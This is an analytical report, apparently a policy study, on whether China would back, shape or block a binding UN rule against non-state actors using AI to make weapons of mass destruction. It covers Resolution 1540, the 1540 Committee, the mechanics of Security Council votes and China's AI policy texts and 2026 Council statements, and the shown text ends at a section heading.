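# China's position on binding international rules against the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction

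## Resolution 1540 and the forms a binding rule on AI misuse could take

China holds that the United Nations should make the global rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and that AI must not help terrorists obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (weapons of mass destruction, or WMD). It also objects to export controls, to rule-making by small groups of states and to outside interference in a country's affairs. A binding international rule against this kind of misuse would fit the first two positions but could easily conflict with these objections. Whether China accepts such a rule will therefore likely depend on what it requires, who writes it and who enforces it.

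The nearest existing model is resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted on 28 April 2004. It obliges every state to keep WMD from non-state actors, which are people or groups, such as terrorist organisations, that do not act under the lawful authority of a state. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a British statement to the Council in March 2026, MacNaughtan called it the only universal and legally binding instrument that does this.

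### How AI could help a non-state actor

Making any of these weapons takes knowledge, materials and practical skill. AI helps mainly with the knowledge and to some extent with the skill. Someone without training can use a general-purpose model to gather scattered published science, understand it and work out what to try when a step fails, while specialised models can help researchers design biological molecules. Neither kind of model supplies the materials, which matters most for nuclear weapons because a group with excellent advice would still need highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

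Officials worry most about biological weapons. On 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, addressed the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1975. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), he warned that AI and biotechnology make the means of developing them easier to obtain, and that the convention provides no way to verify compliance. Two weeks earlier he had told the Security Council that AI can amplify risks in the life sciences, as China's state news agency Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These warnings come from a political office and do not measure how much help AI gives, and they barely address chemical weapons.

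Below, AI misuse means the use of AI by non-state actors to help develop, obtain or use WMD. It excludes military uses of AI, which are the subject of separate and much more active diplomacy.

### What resolution 1540 requires

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose duties on all states once it has found a threat to peace. Resolution 1540 opens by affirming that the spread of WMD is such a threat. The Council then uses "decides" for what states must do and "calls upon" for what it is only urging them to do. The full text, which appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004), contains three main binding paragraphs.

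Paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540 forbids states to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use WMD. Paragraph 2 obliges each state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things, attempting them, taking part as accomplices, or assisting or financing them. Paragraph 3 requires states to account for sensitive items, secure and physically protect them, police their borders against trafficking, and maintain export controls, which are national rules that require permission to send sensitive goods, software or knowledge abroad. These controls must also cover transit, re-export, financing and the final user, with penalties for breaches.

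The softer paragraphs encourage national control lists, invite richer states to assist poorer ones, and call on governments to inform industry of its obligations. Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution alters any state's rights or duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the chemical and biological weapons conventions. The preamble states that non-proliferation should not hamper cooperation for peaceful purposes and that peaceful purposes should not serve as a cover for proliferation, so governments on both sides of disputes over export controls can cite it.

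The laws required by paragraph 2 must be "appropriate" and "effective", two words that recur through paragraph 3 and that the resolution does not define. Pakistan's ambassador told the Council after the vote that the sponsors had given assurances that they did not seek to prescribe specific legislation, which remained a matter for each state. He also shared the view that the Council could not legislate for the world. Britain's ambassador stressed in the same meeting that the text bound every member state without favour. Every state must therefore have a law, but it can largely choose what that law says. If the Council copied this wording into a rule on AI misuse, one state could require licences for powerful models while another only added a line to its criminal code, and both could report that they had complied.

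Resolution 1540 does not mention AI, but parts of it already apply. Somebody who builds a chemical weapon with a chatbot's help breaks the law that paragraph 2 requires states to have, just as if they had used a library. Paragraph 3 covers "related materials", which the resolution defines to include technology that is on national control lists and could be used to make WMD. A state could therefore bring a specialised biological design model under the resolution by listing it. But a company that makes a general-purpose model does not intend to help terrorists, so it is hardly an accomplice, and no paragraph obliges a state to make the company test its models for dangerous abilities, refuse dangerous requests or guard its model weights (the files that allow whoever holds them to run the system). A new rule could just confirm that the existing duties apply to AI, or it could also regulate these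 companies, which would require much more of both China and the United States.

### The Committee and the 2027 review

All fifteen Council members sit on the 1540 Committee, which monitors how states carry out the resolution and arranges assistance for those that ask. The Committee works from national reports and has no power under the resolution to inspect or punish. The Council set it up in 2004 for two years at most, but has renewed it ever since. The most recent renewal, in resolution 2663 of November 2022, runs to 30 November 2032, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). Resolution 2663 also requires two comprehensive reviews of how states are implementing 1540, the first before December 2027.

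By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 member states had submitted a first report and 157 had named a contact point, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. The Committee's Group of Experts had six members instead of nine. Its proposals go ahead only if no Committee member objects. The United States wants to loosen this rule, while Russia wants to keep it. MacNaughtan complained that "unwarranted objections" had kept the experts away from outreach events.

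To prepare for the review, the Committee agreed a paper on procedure in December 2025 and has begun to update its matrices, the tables that set each state's laws beside each duty. AI has a marginal place in this work. In June 2026 the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) took part in a university symposium on how AI and "intangible technology transfers", meaning know-how or software that crosses a border without a physical shipment, change the risks that 1540 addresses. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) describes the meeting and includes an interview with the British diplomat who coordinated the Committee's programme for 2026. The previous year's programme had failed after six revisions. She explained that the 2026 programme passed on a single draft partly because it deliberately avoided areas that could have led to disagreement. That approach would make it hard to include a paragraph on AI.

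In the last review, in 2022, members disagreed even over how to refer to new and emerging technologies. They negotiated for more than two months after the first draft of the report, and Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes the resulting recommendations as "fairly general". China and Russia opposed major changes to the Committee's mandate or working methods. Still, China's representative said after the vote on resolution 2663 that the Committee should address evolving proliferation risks while respecting the leading role of states. That position leaves room for the Committee to address AI, though perhaps not to create many new mechanisms for doing so.

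### Votes, vetoes and what counts as blocking

A Council resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour and can be vetoed by a vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). By long practice an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a text can let it through without endorsing it. The United States and Russia did this in December 2026, when the Council adopted its first resolution on the humanitarian effect of emerging warfare technology, according to *UN adopts resolution to protect hospitals in war zones* (Massoud, 2026). A resolution also fails if seven members do not vote in favour, so China can block one alone with a veto or, less conspicuously, by abstaining if six others also withhold their support.

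China could *back*, *shape* or *block* a binding text. Backing it means voting for it much as its sponsors wrote it. Shaping it means letting it pass only after changes, whether China then votes in favour or abstains. Blocking it means stopping it with a veto or the threat of one. The threat is usually enough because sponsors seldom want a public defeat, so the voting record alone is a poor guide to what China has blocked.

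The unanimous vote for the 2022 renewal hid considerable disagreement. Mexico, which chaired the Committee and drafted the resolution, circulated a text on 14 November with an annex on the role of the experts. After three revisions it put the text under silence procedure, in which a draft stands unless somebody objects by a deadline. Russia objected, and Mexico dropped the annex. Russia still proposed a rival text, apparently because it opposed a paragraph on women's participation, and Mexico moved that paragraph into the preamble, where it carries less weight. Russia then withdrew its text, and the Council adopted resolution 2663 by fifteen votes to none. In the terms used here, Russia shaped the resolution. China and India had also preferred to settle the experts' role inside the Committee, so China got what it wanted on that point with far less exposure than Russia.

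The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously, with China voting in favour (*Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)*, 2004). Negotiations before the vote had changed the draft.

### Four possible texts

A **new Chapter VII resolution on AI misuse** would be the fastest way to bind every state. The Council would have to find that AI misuse threatens peace, or treat it as part of the threat it identified in 2004, and then decide what states must do. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, concluded that the implications of AI for findings of a threat to peace "remain underdeveloped". It also judged that the permanent members lack the consensus needed for a new Council body or agenda item on AI, and recommended adapting existing tools instead.

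The United States, like China, could veto a binding Council resolution on AI misuse. The Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). That week the United States rejected international AI controls, while China called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). In November, President Trump repeated the American position while President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But the United States is among the firmest supporters of resolution 1540, and it might accept a rule presented as non-proliferation that it would refuse as AI regulation. This gives sponsors a reason to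 keep the text narrow.

An **extension of resolution 1540 through its review** would follow the Center's advice. The review's report could recommend how states should apply paragraphs 2 and 3 to AI, but it would not create duties. For that, the Council would need to adopt a further resolution, as it reserved the right to do in paragraph 11, and the veto would apply again. The Committee stage is in one respect harder than the Council stage, because all fifteen members must accept the report, while a resolution needs only nine votes and no veto.

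A **negotiated treaty** would let many more states take part in the drafting. However, it would bind only those that ratified it, and a terrorist group can work from a country that did not. It would also be slow. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years. CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that their November 2026 talks ended in an agreement that left open whether future measures would be legally binding, after opposition from the United States and Russia.

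A **General Assembly resolution** is the easiest to obtain, because every UN member has one vote and nobody has a veto, but on a subject like this the Assembly can only recommend. It has considered related topics. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved one text on military AI by 166 votes to 5 and another on AI in the command of nuclear weapons by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). A year later, a different committee approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by a much narrower margin, 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). None of the three texts deals with terrorists and WMD.

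| Text | Who has to agree | Whom it binds | What China can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Chapter VII resolution | Nine Council members, with no veto | Every state | Veto it |
| Extension of 1540 through its review | All fifteen Committee members for recommendations; the Council for new duties | Nobody through recommendations; every state through a Council decision | Object in the Committee, or veto in the Council |
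| Negotiated treaty | The negotiating states, often by consensus | States that ratify it | Object where consensus is the rule; otherwise stay out |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of the states voting | Nobody | Vote against it, without being able to stop it |

Searches of public sources in December 2026 found no draft binding text on AI and WMD, in the Council or elsewhere. One could still exist, since delegations often circulate drafts privately first. In his November speech to the Council, Guterres asked states to work towards a multilateral framework for AI risk management with independent oversight, Xinhua reported. He also maintained his call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not call for one on AI and WMD.

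## What China's AI policy documents say about misuse, weapons and binding rules

Since 2023 China has published several texts on how the world should govern AI, including a presidential initiative, a conference declaration, an action plan and two white papers (formal statements of government policy). None of them is legally binding, but they matter for a negotiation on AI misuse because Chinese diplomats reuse their phrases and other governments can quote those phrases back. The texts never define "misuse", which could cover anything from stealing personal data to making a weapon.

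### From the 2023 Initiative to the 2025 Action Plan

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the full text, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two days later. The initiative carries the authority of China's head of state, but it is one government's proposal, and China introduces its proposals with "we would like to suggest the following".

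In one sentence, China calls for joint efforts to "prevent and fight against" misuse of AI by terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational criminal groups, but does not specify what these groups might do with AI. In the next sentence, it asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. The word "weapon" does not appear in the text.

China wants international AI norms "based on broad consensus", meaning wide agreement among states, including developing countries. It recommends "a gradual approach" and supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", but does not say what powers the institution would have. China also proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", without specifying the levels, who would do the testing or whether the system would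 be national or international.

The Initiative uses the verbs "should", "call on", "support" and "oppose", but never "we will". Its most specific passages concern what China opposes, such as "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures". This wording comes from an official English translation, so small differences between texts may reflect translation choices more than policy.

China then sent the Initiative to the UN. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) lists the Biological Weapons Convention among its agenda items, along with sustainable development and the criminal use of information technology. Chinese diplomats may have included the convention because they saw a connection between AI and biological weapons, but given the range of items, they may have just wanted as many readers as possible.

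In July 2024, the city of Shanghai released the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance during the World AI Conference, according to China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024). The declaration has since become national policy, or close to it. The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control lists it among China's official positions on a page headed *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. The department also handles nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but lists its positions on them under separate headings.

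The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), as published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, makes the firmest promise on non-state actors in any of these texts: "We will work together to prevent" terrorists, extremist forces and criminal groups from using AI "for illegal activities". This wording covers the use of AI to make WMD without mentioning it, because resolution 1540 already obliges every state to outlaw the making of WMD by such groups. The promise's weakness is that the Declaration has no list of signatories, so readers cannot tell which governments, if any, "we" includes besides China.

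On testing, the document does no more than "encourage" countries to make laws and set up assessment systems based on risk levels, "in light of their national conditions". Resolution 1540 leaves states similar freedom over the content of their laws. Internationally, the document supports the UN "as the main channel" and advocates a global governance mechanism. It does not mention military uses of AI, which China had raised in 2023.

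The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) also drops the references to terrorists and criminals. The World AI Conference published the plan on 26 July 2025, and China's Foreign Ministry posted it in full. Most of its thirteen points concern development: infrastructure, data, energy, industry and help for poorer countries. It typically uses the phrase "we need to", which assigns tasks to everyone collectively without making anyone in particular responsible.

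Point 10, on safety, calls for timely risk assessment, management by category and tier, a testing system, sharing of threat information and preparations for emergencies. It also proposes to "explore traceability management systems for AI services" to prevent misuse and abuse. Traceability would let investigators find out who had used a service and for what. It could help identify a person who had asked a chatbot about nerve agents, but it would do little about someone running a downloaded model on a private computer.

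The plan's most useful difference from the Initiative also concerns downloadable models. In 2023 China asked for AI technologies to be "available to the public under open-source terms", with no exception for dangerous ones. The 2025 plan calls for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities and for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". It does not define "sensitive", but the qualification implies that some resources should not flow freely. A rule on models that could help to make WMD would need to start from that idea.

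Point 11 again makes the UN the main channel. It supports two new UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which study and discuss AI but cannot impose duties on states.

### The arms control white paper

The State Council Information Office, which publishes policy statements for China's cabinet, issued *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* on 27 November 2025. The document's fourth chapter covers three emerging fields: outer space, cyberspace and the military uses of AI. China proposes that the UN play "a pivotal role" in building frameworks and standards for all three, "based on broad consensus". China also says that exclusive rules made by blocs of countries cannot replace "universally accepted international norms".

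In the chapter, China calls for different kinds of rules in each field. On outer space, it calls a negotiated "legally binding instrument" on arms control "the fundamental solution" and points to a draft treaty that it and Russia first submitted in 2008. On cyberspace, it encourages "new international legal instruments", to be discussed by all parties "when condition permits". On military AI, it supports a "universally inclusive international mechanism" and a governance framework based on broad consensus, but does not ask for binding law. This contrast is the best textual evidence that the omission was deliberate, though it is not conclusive, since China has had many more years to work out its position on space.

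The AI passage does include commitments by China itself. China says it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and "takes necessary measures to mitigate proliferation risks". The second commitment probably refers to the spread of AI-enabled military systems rather than WMD, since the passage is about military AI. China had used similar wording, also about military AI, in an April 2025 submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), where it asked states to "reduce proliferation risks" without hindering innovation and peaceful uses.

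The white paper comes closest to addressing AI misuse in the first paragraph of its next chapter, on nonproliferation. China writes there that progress in science and technology has made the risk of non-state actors acquiring WMD, which is the risk that resolution 1540 addresses, "more multifaceted". The sentence does not name AI, though readers will naturally think of it after the preceding chapter on emerging technologies, and it proposes no remedy. The sentences that follow turn to unilateralism, double standards and the restrictions that developing countries face.

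China does explicitly connect AI with one class of WMD, chemical weapons. In an earlier passage, it describes the convergence of "emerging technologies such as AI" with security concerns about dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, as "increasingly prominent". It also reports holding a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. UN officials worry mostly about AI and biological weapons, but China's passage on biosecurity, which warns that people could misuse new biotechnologies, does not mention AI.

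### The 2026 texts

A second white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, came out in June 2026. Its short passage on AI, in the version CGTN published, adds little and does not mention terrorists or WMD. In it, China supports a central role for the UN, a governance system "with broad consensus" and human control over weapon systems.

At the opening session of the July 2026 World AI Conference, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, said that countries should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "prevent abuses and malicious use" and keep AI under human control. He wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", which is more urgent than the "gradual approach" of 2023. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase that could apply to many security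 rules, depending on who is judging.

Xi gave numbers and a time period for what China itself would do to help other countries use AI, but not for its commitments on safety. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes, develop AI application centres with six regional and intergovernmental groupings, and enable 30 countries to use an AI weather-warning system.

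The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) also issued a fifteen-point Chair's Statement. A chair's statement gives the chair's account of a meeting, and participants do not have to agree to it. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) dates this one to 17 July, the first day of the four-day conference, so it can hardly reflect what participants from more than 100 countries and international organisations discussed later.

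Point 10 repeats, in almost the same words, the 2023 call to "jointly prevent and fight against" the abuse and malicious use of AI by terrorist and extremist forces and criminal groups. The same sentence adds a new proposal, that countries should "establish necessary crisis management and emergency response mechanisms on a global scale". This is the most practical international measure that China has linked to the danger from terrorists. However, crisis management deals mainly with an attack or accident once it has begun, while resolution 1540 is meant to stop terrorists from obtaining the means to attack.

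Point 8 of the Chair's Statement says that "global leading AI enterprises" should develop their systems prudently, equip large language models with "necessary guardrails" and deploy frontier models safely. Resolution 1540 places no such duty on developers, so the idea could fill a gap. But the statement offers it as advice to companies, in a passage about threats to banks, power grids and other infrastructure, and does not ask governments to enforce it.

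On 16 July Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement that founds the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries became founding members, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). An agreement that creates an intergovernmental organisation is a treaty, so China has no objection in principle to signing binding texts about AI. The ministry describes the agreement's purpose as promoting cooperation and governance and steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and mentions no duty to prevent misuse.

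### What the documents leave out

| Text | Terrorists using AI | AI and WMD | Form of international rules for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, 2023 | "Prevent and fight against" misuse | Nothing | Norms by broad consensus; talks on a UN institution |
| Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | "We will work together to prevent" illegal use | Nothing | A global mechanism, with the UN as main channel |
| Action Plan, 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | A "widely recognized" safety framework |
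| Arms control white paper, 2025 | Non-state actors and WMD, without naming AI | Dual-use chemicals | For military AI, an inclusive mechanism and broad consensus |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | "Malicious use", with no users named | Nothing | A consensus-based framework "at an early date" |
| Chair's Statement, July 2026 | "Jointly prevent and fight against" misuse | Nothing | Consensus-based standards; global crisis mechanisms |

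None of these six texts calls for a legally binding instrument on any aspect of AI or proposes that the Security Council adopt a measure on it. None mentions terrorists, AI and WMD in the same sentence, although the white paper mentions all three.

The absence of a proposal for a Security Council resolution from the Initiative and the Action Plan is weak evidence of China's position, because both are general documents on AI governance and governments often save specific proposals for negotiations. Its absence from the arms control white paper is stronger evidence, because one would expect to find such a proposal there. In the white paper, China says that it supports the implementation of resolution 1540 and takes part in the work of the 1540 Committee, but it does not say that the resolution should cover AI.

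On 15 September 2026, Bloomberg asked the Foreign Ministry about the risk that AI could help to make biological weapons, according to Beijing Daily's *中方如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险* (2026). Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) describes what appears to be the same exchange. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China takes the risks of AI seriously and is improving its laws and standards "to prevent the abuse and misuse of AI". He cited a new edition of China's domestic safety framework and repeated that the UN should be the main channel. Xinhua's account of his answer contains nothing about biological weapons.

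### A programme for rules or diplomatic positioning

One can read these texts as a programme that China is still developing. It announced a gradual approach in 2023 and has added to it since. It first supported talks about an institution, then supported two UN bodies in 2025. In July 2025 it proposed a cooperation organisation, and an agreement was signed within a year. The texts included emergency response as one item in a list in 2025 and called for mechanisms "on a global scale" in 2026. Guterres (2026) called the new organisation the "natural development" of Xi's Initiative, though he was speaking as a guest at the ceremony. Yao (2026) argued in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* that the fifteen points of the Chair's Statement together form a new framework for global governance. Yao works at Fudan University in Shanghai, and China's state news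 agency published the article.

Some outside specialists also see a change in China's approach. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum from a Stanford University project, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, and called its new prominence "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". She linked the shift to the progress of Chinese models, which gives Beijing more reason to engage with other countries' concerns. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified Xi's first known reference specifically to loss of control over AI. These observations support the view that China is taking AI risk more seriously. But loss of control is about how AI systems behave, and a government could worry a lot about that without wanting new duties concerning terrorists.

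The documents can also be read as diplomatic positioning that commits China to little. Their choice of verbs and their lack of definitions and deadlines support this reading. So does the passage on terrorists, which was dropped in 2025 and returned in 2026 almost unchanged. If officials had been developing a policy on AI misuse, one would expect at least an example of what terrorists might do or some indication of which AI capabilities are dangerous.

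The follow-up has also focused on development and technical cooperation rather than weapons or binding rules. The new organisation's main functions include technical standards, interoperability and support for open source, according to the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. Two other Chinese proposals from July 2026 are similar. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a development plan covering eight areas, including data, computing power and open source. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal on standards, infrastructure, data protection and safety measures for AI systems that act on a user's behalf. In October, China released a progress report on its plan for AI training and assistance, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building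 cooperation* (2026).

Critics have made similar points about China's wider diplomacy. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, found that almost half of the June 2026 white paper lists Beijing's achievements in expanding its influence. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the same paper as balancing global ambitions with financial restraint. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described the new organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology.

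The two readings are compatible if general AI governance is considered separately from AI misuse. China has a programme for general AI governance and has carried out parts of it quickly. On misuse, it has a position that it has repeated for three years and hardly developed. Nothing in the documents would prevent China from voting for a binding rule, and a sponsor could borrow much of their language on terrorists, national laws and testing. But China could also cite "broad consensus" to oppose almost any text that lacked wide support, without contradicting anything it has published.

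The UN Security Council debated conflict resolution and rapid technological change on 24 November 2026. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, urged support for the UN as the main channel, defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes, and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Xinhua did not report him proposing any measure by the Council itself.

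## Misuse by non-state actors: the danger China agrees to name

Xinhua's report of Fu Cong's November speech does not mention terrorists. Fu had spoken about them in the Council twice earlier in 2026, and those statements are the most direct evidence of China's position on AI misuse. Their scope depends on who counts as a non-state actor.

### Who counts as a non-state actor

Under resolution 1540, a non-state actor is any person or group acting without a state's lawful authority, regardless of motive or size. The term covers a doomsday sect, a smuggling ring and a student working alone, whether or not any government calls them terrorists. It excludes a government's own weapons laboratory and an army that uses AI to choose targets.

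China's usual list is shorter and includes only groups: terrorist organisations, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups. It leaves out people working alone, though AI probably makes more difference to them than to an organisation that can recruit its own chemists.

Separating non-state actors from states suits China as a permanent member of the UN Security Council. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises them as nuclear-weapon states. A rule about non-state actors does not restrict these states' arsenals or their military use of AI. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). He wants states to use it responsibly,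 whereas China wants terrorists not to use AI at all.

The other permanent members benefit from the separation as much as China does, which helps explain why resolution 1540 passed unanimously. The separation also makes legal sense. Treaties already restrict what states may do with these weapons, but they cannot bind a terrorist group directly, so the duty has to fall on the states where such a group might operate.

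Governments can also condemn terrorism together without accusing one another. On 11 September 2026 the UN Security Council issued a presidential statement, which needs the agreement of all fifteen members, expressing deep concern over terrorists' growing use of new technologies. The statement called on states to cooperate against this, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026). The article mentions drones and the internet, but not AI or WMD.

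### What China told the Council in 2026

At the Council's 16 March briefing on the 1540 Committee, China asked all countries to regulate AI, gene editing and synthetic biology so that non-state actors cannot misuse them for proliferation, according to the UN's record (S/PV.10122). China also named the UN as the main channel for setting norms.

The rest of the statement was more familiar. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports that Fu praised the Committee's work and described regional conflicts, terrorism and the spread of WMD as persistent threats. He called for attention to the root causes of proliferation and the legitimate security concerns of all countries. He urged states to strengthen their non-proliferation laws and institutions, promoted two of China's diplomatic initiatives, and objected to the abuse of export controls.

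China's request about AI is more specific than anything in its six main policy texts because it connects AI, non-state actors and proliferation. It follows the design of resolution 1540, in which each state makes its own rules for a common purpose. It also covers developers, at least by implication, since a state can hardly regulate AI without regulating the companies that make it.

Still, China asked states to regulate but did not propose that the Council require them to. Fu evidently accepts binding law on non-proliferation, since he listed resolution 1540 with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as an important international legal instrument. But for emerging technologies he spoke of "norms" and "governance frameworks", which could be either voluntary or binding.

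Fu spoke about terrorists again on 23 September, at the Council's high-level meeting on AI and international security. According to Xinhua, whose account is the fullest published, he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for a resolute fight against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups. Separately, he asked states to be prudent with military AI, avoid an arms race and keep the final decision in human hands. He also wanted a global governance framework with broad consensus soon. The account contains nothing about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons in the hands of terrorists.

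Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, did raise the subject at that meeting. He proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted ways for states to verify commitments and common standards for testing models. The ban itself would add little to existing law, because the Biological Weapons Convention and resolution 1540 already prohibit making such weapons by any means. The verification and testing would add much more. Xinhua does not report any response from Fu.

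Other permanent members were also cautious. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause, and Russia's deputy ambassador wanted states to decide on controls at national level, Xinhua reported. France, which chaired the meeting, was the most ambitious of the five in this account. Its foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN. China's call for a UN framework is closer to the French position than to the American one, though Fu did not say whether the framework should be binding.

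By 24 November the statement no longer mentioned non-state actors. In Xinhua's report, Fu made two points, both about states. Fu described AI and unmanned systems as possible tools for peace and possible causes of escalation, and opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty.

| Meeting in 2026 | Users of AI named | Link to WMD | What China asked for | Request for a binding text |
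|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March, 1540 Committee | Non-state actors | Yes | Regulation by all countries; norms made through the UN | None reported |
| 23 September, AI and international security | Terrorists, extremists, transnational criminals | No | Better regulation and cooperation; a framework with broad consensus | None reported |
| 24 November, conflict resolution and technology | None | No | The UN as main channel; protection of peaceful uses | None reported |

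The September and November statements are known mainly through Xinhua's summaries, which could omit a detail but would be less likely to omit a Chinese proposal for a new binding resolution, because that would be news.

China's wording seems to follow the subject of each meeting. At a briefing on non-proliferation, it linked AI to proliferation. At a meeting on AI, it used the language of its 2023 Initiative, and in a debate about conflict, it talked about relations between states. This is normal diplomatic practice, but China has not yet made its most specific request outside the 1540 setting. A sponsor seeking Chinese support would do best to start with the March wording.

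### What China requires at home

China's domestic guidance describes the danger in more detail than its diplomats do. China's national standards committee for cybersecurity first published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document, in September 2024. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, lists as a separate risk the loss of control over knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

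The framework also explains how this could happen. Developers train models on broad collections of text, which include basic scientific knowledge relevant to these weapons. Many systems can also search for documents and use them in an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Extremists or terrorists could combine the model's knowledge with retrieved documents to learn how to design, make and use a weapon, which would make existing controls less effective. The 2024 version had already recommended keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of the training material.

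By 2025, China's technical experts had described a plausible way someone could use a chatbot to make a weapon, while its diplomatic texts still referred to terrorists in general terms or not at all. This complicates the view that China has hardly thought about AI misuse.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. It updates the classification of risks and adds recommendations on technical countermeasures and governance, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Zhang's summary does not mention weapons. The Foreign Ministry cited Version 3.0 when Bloomberg asked about biological weapons.

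The framework's recommendations are not binding on companies and carry no penalties. However, Chinese regulators sometimes turn such guidance into standards that companies must meet to register a product, so companies have some reason to follow it early.

Binding Chinese law addresses biological weapons and AI-generated content separately. The 2021 Biosecurity Law forbids anyone to develop, make, acquire or stockpile biological weapons, which is the type of prohibition that paragraph 2 of resolution 1540 requires. The 2023 interim rules on generative AI forbid services to produce content that promotes terrorism or extremism. But those rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they would do little about a foreign user who had downloaded a Chinese model. They also contain no specific test of whether a model can help somebody make a weapon.

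Some Chinese institutes do run such tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a risk analysis of leading Chinese and foreign models that covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception and other dangers. It sorted results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached the red zone. But the researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and they wanted more detailed study before drawing firmer conclusions. These tests are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

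A Council resolution that only required each state to outlaw AI misuse would therefore require almost nothing new of China. But Beijing would have to turn recommendations into law if a resolution required companies to test models for weapons knowledge before release. Chinese specialists already know how to do such testing, so the difficulty would be more political and commercial than technical.

### The talks with the United States

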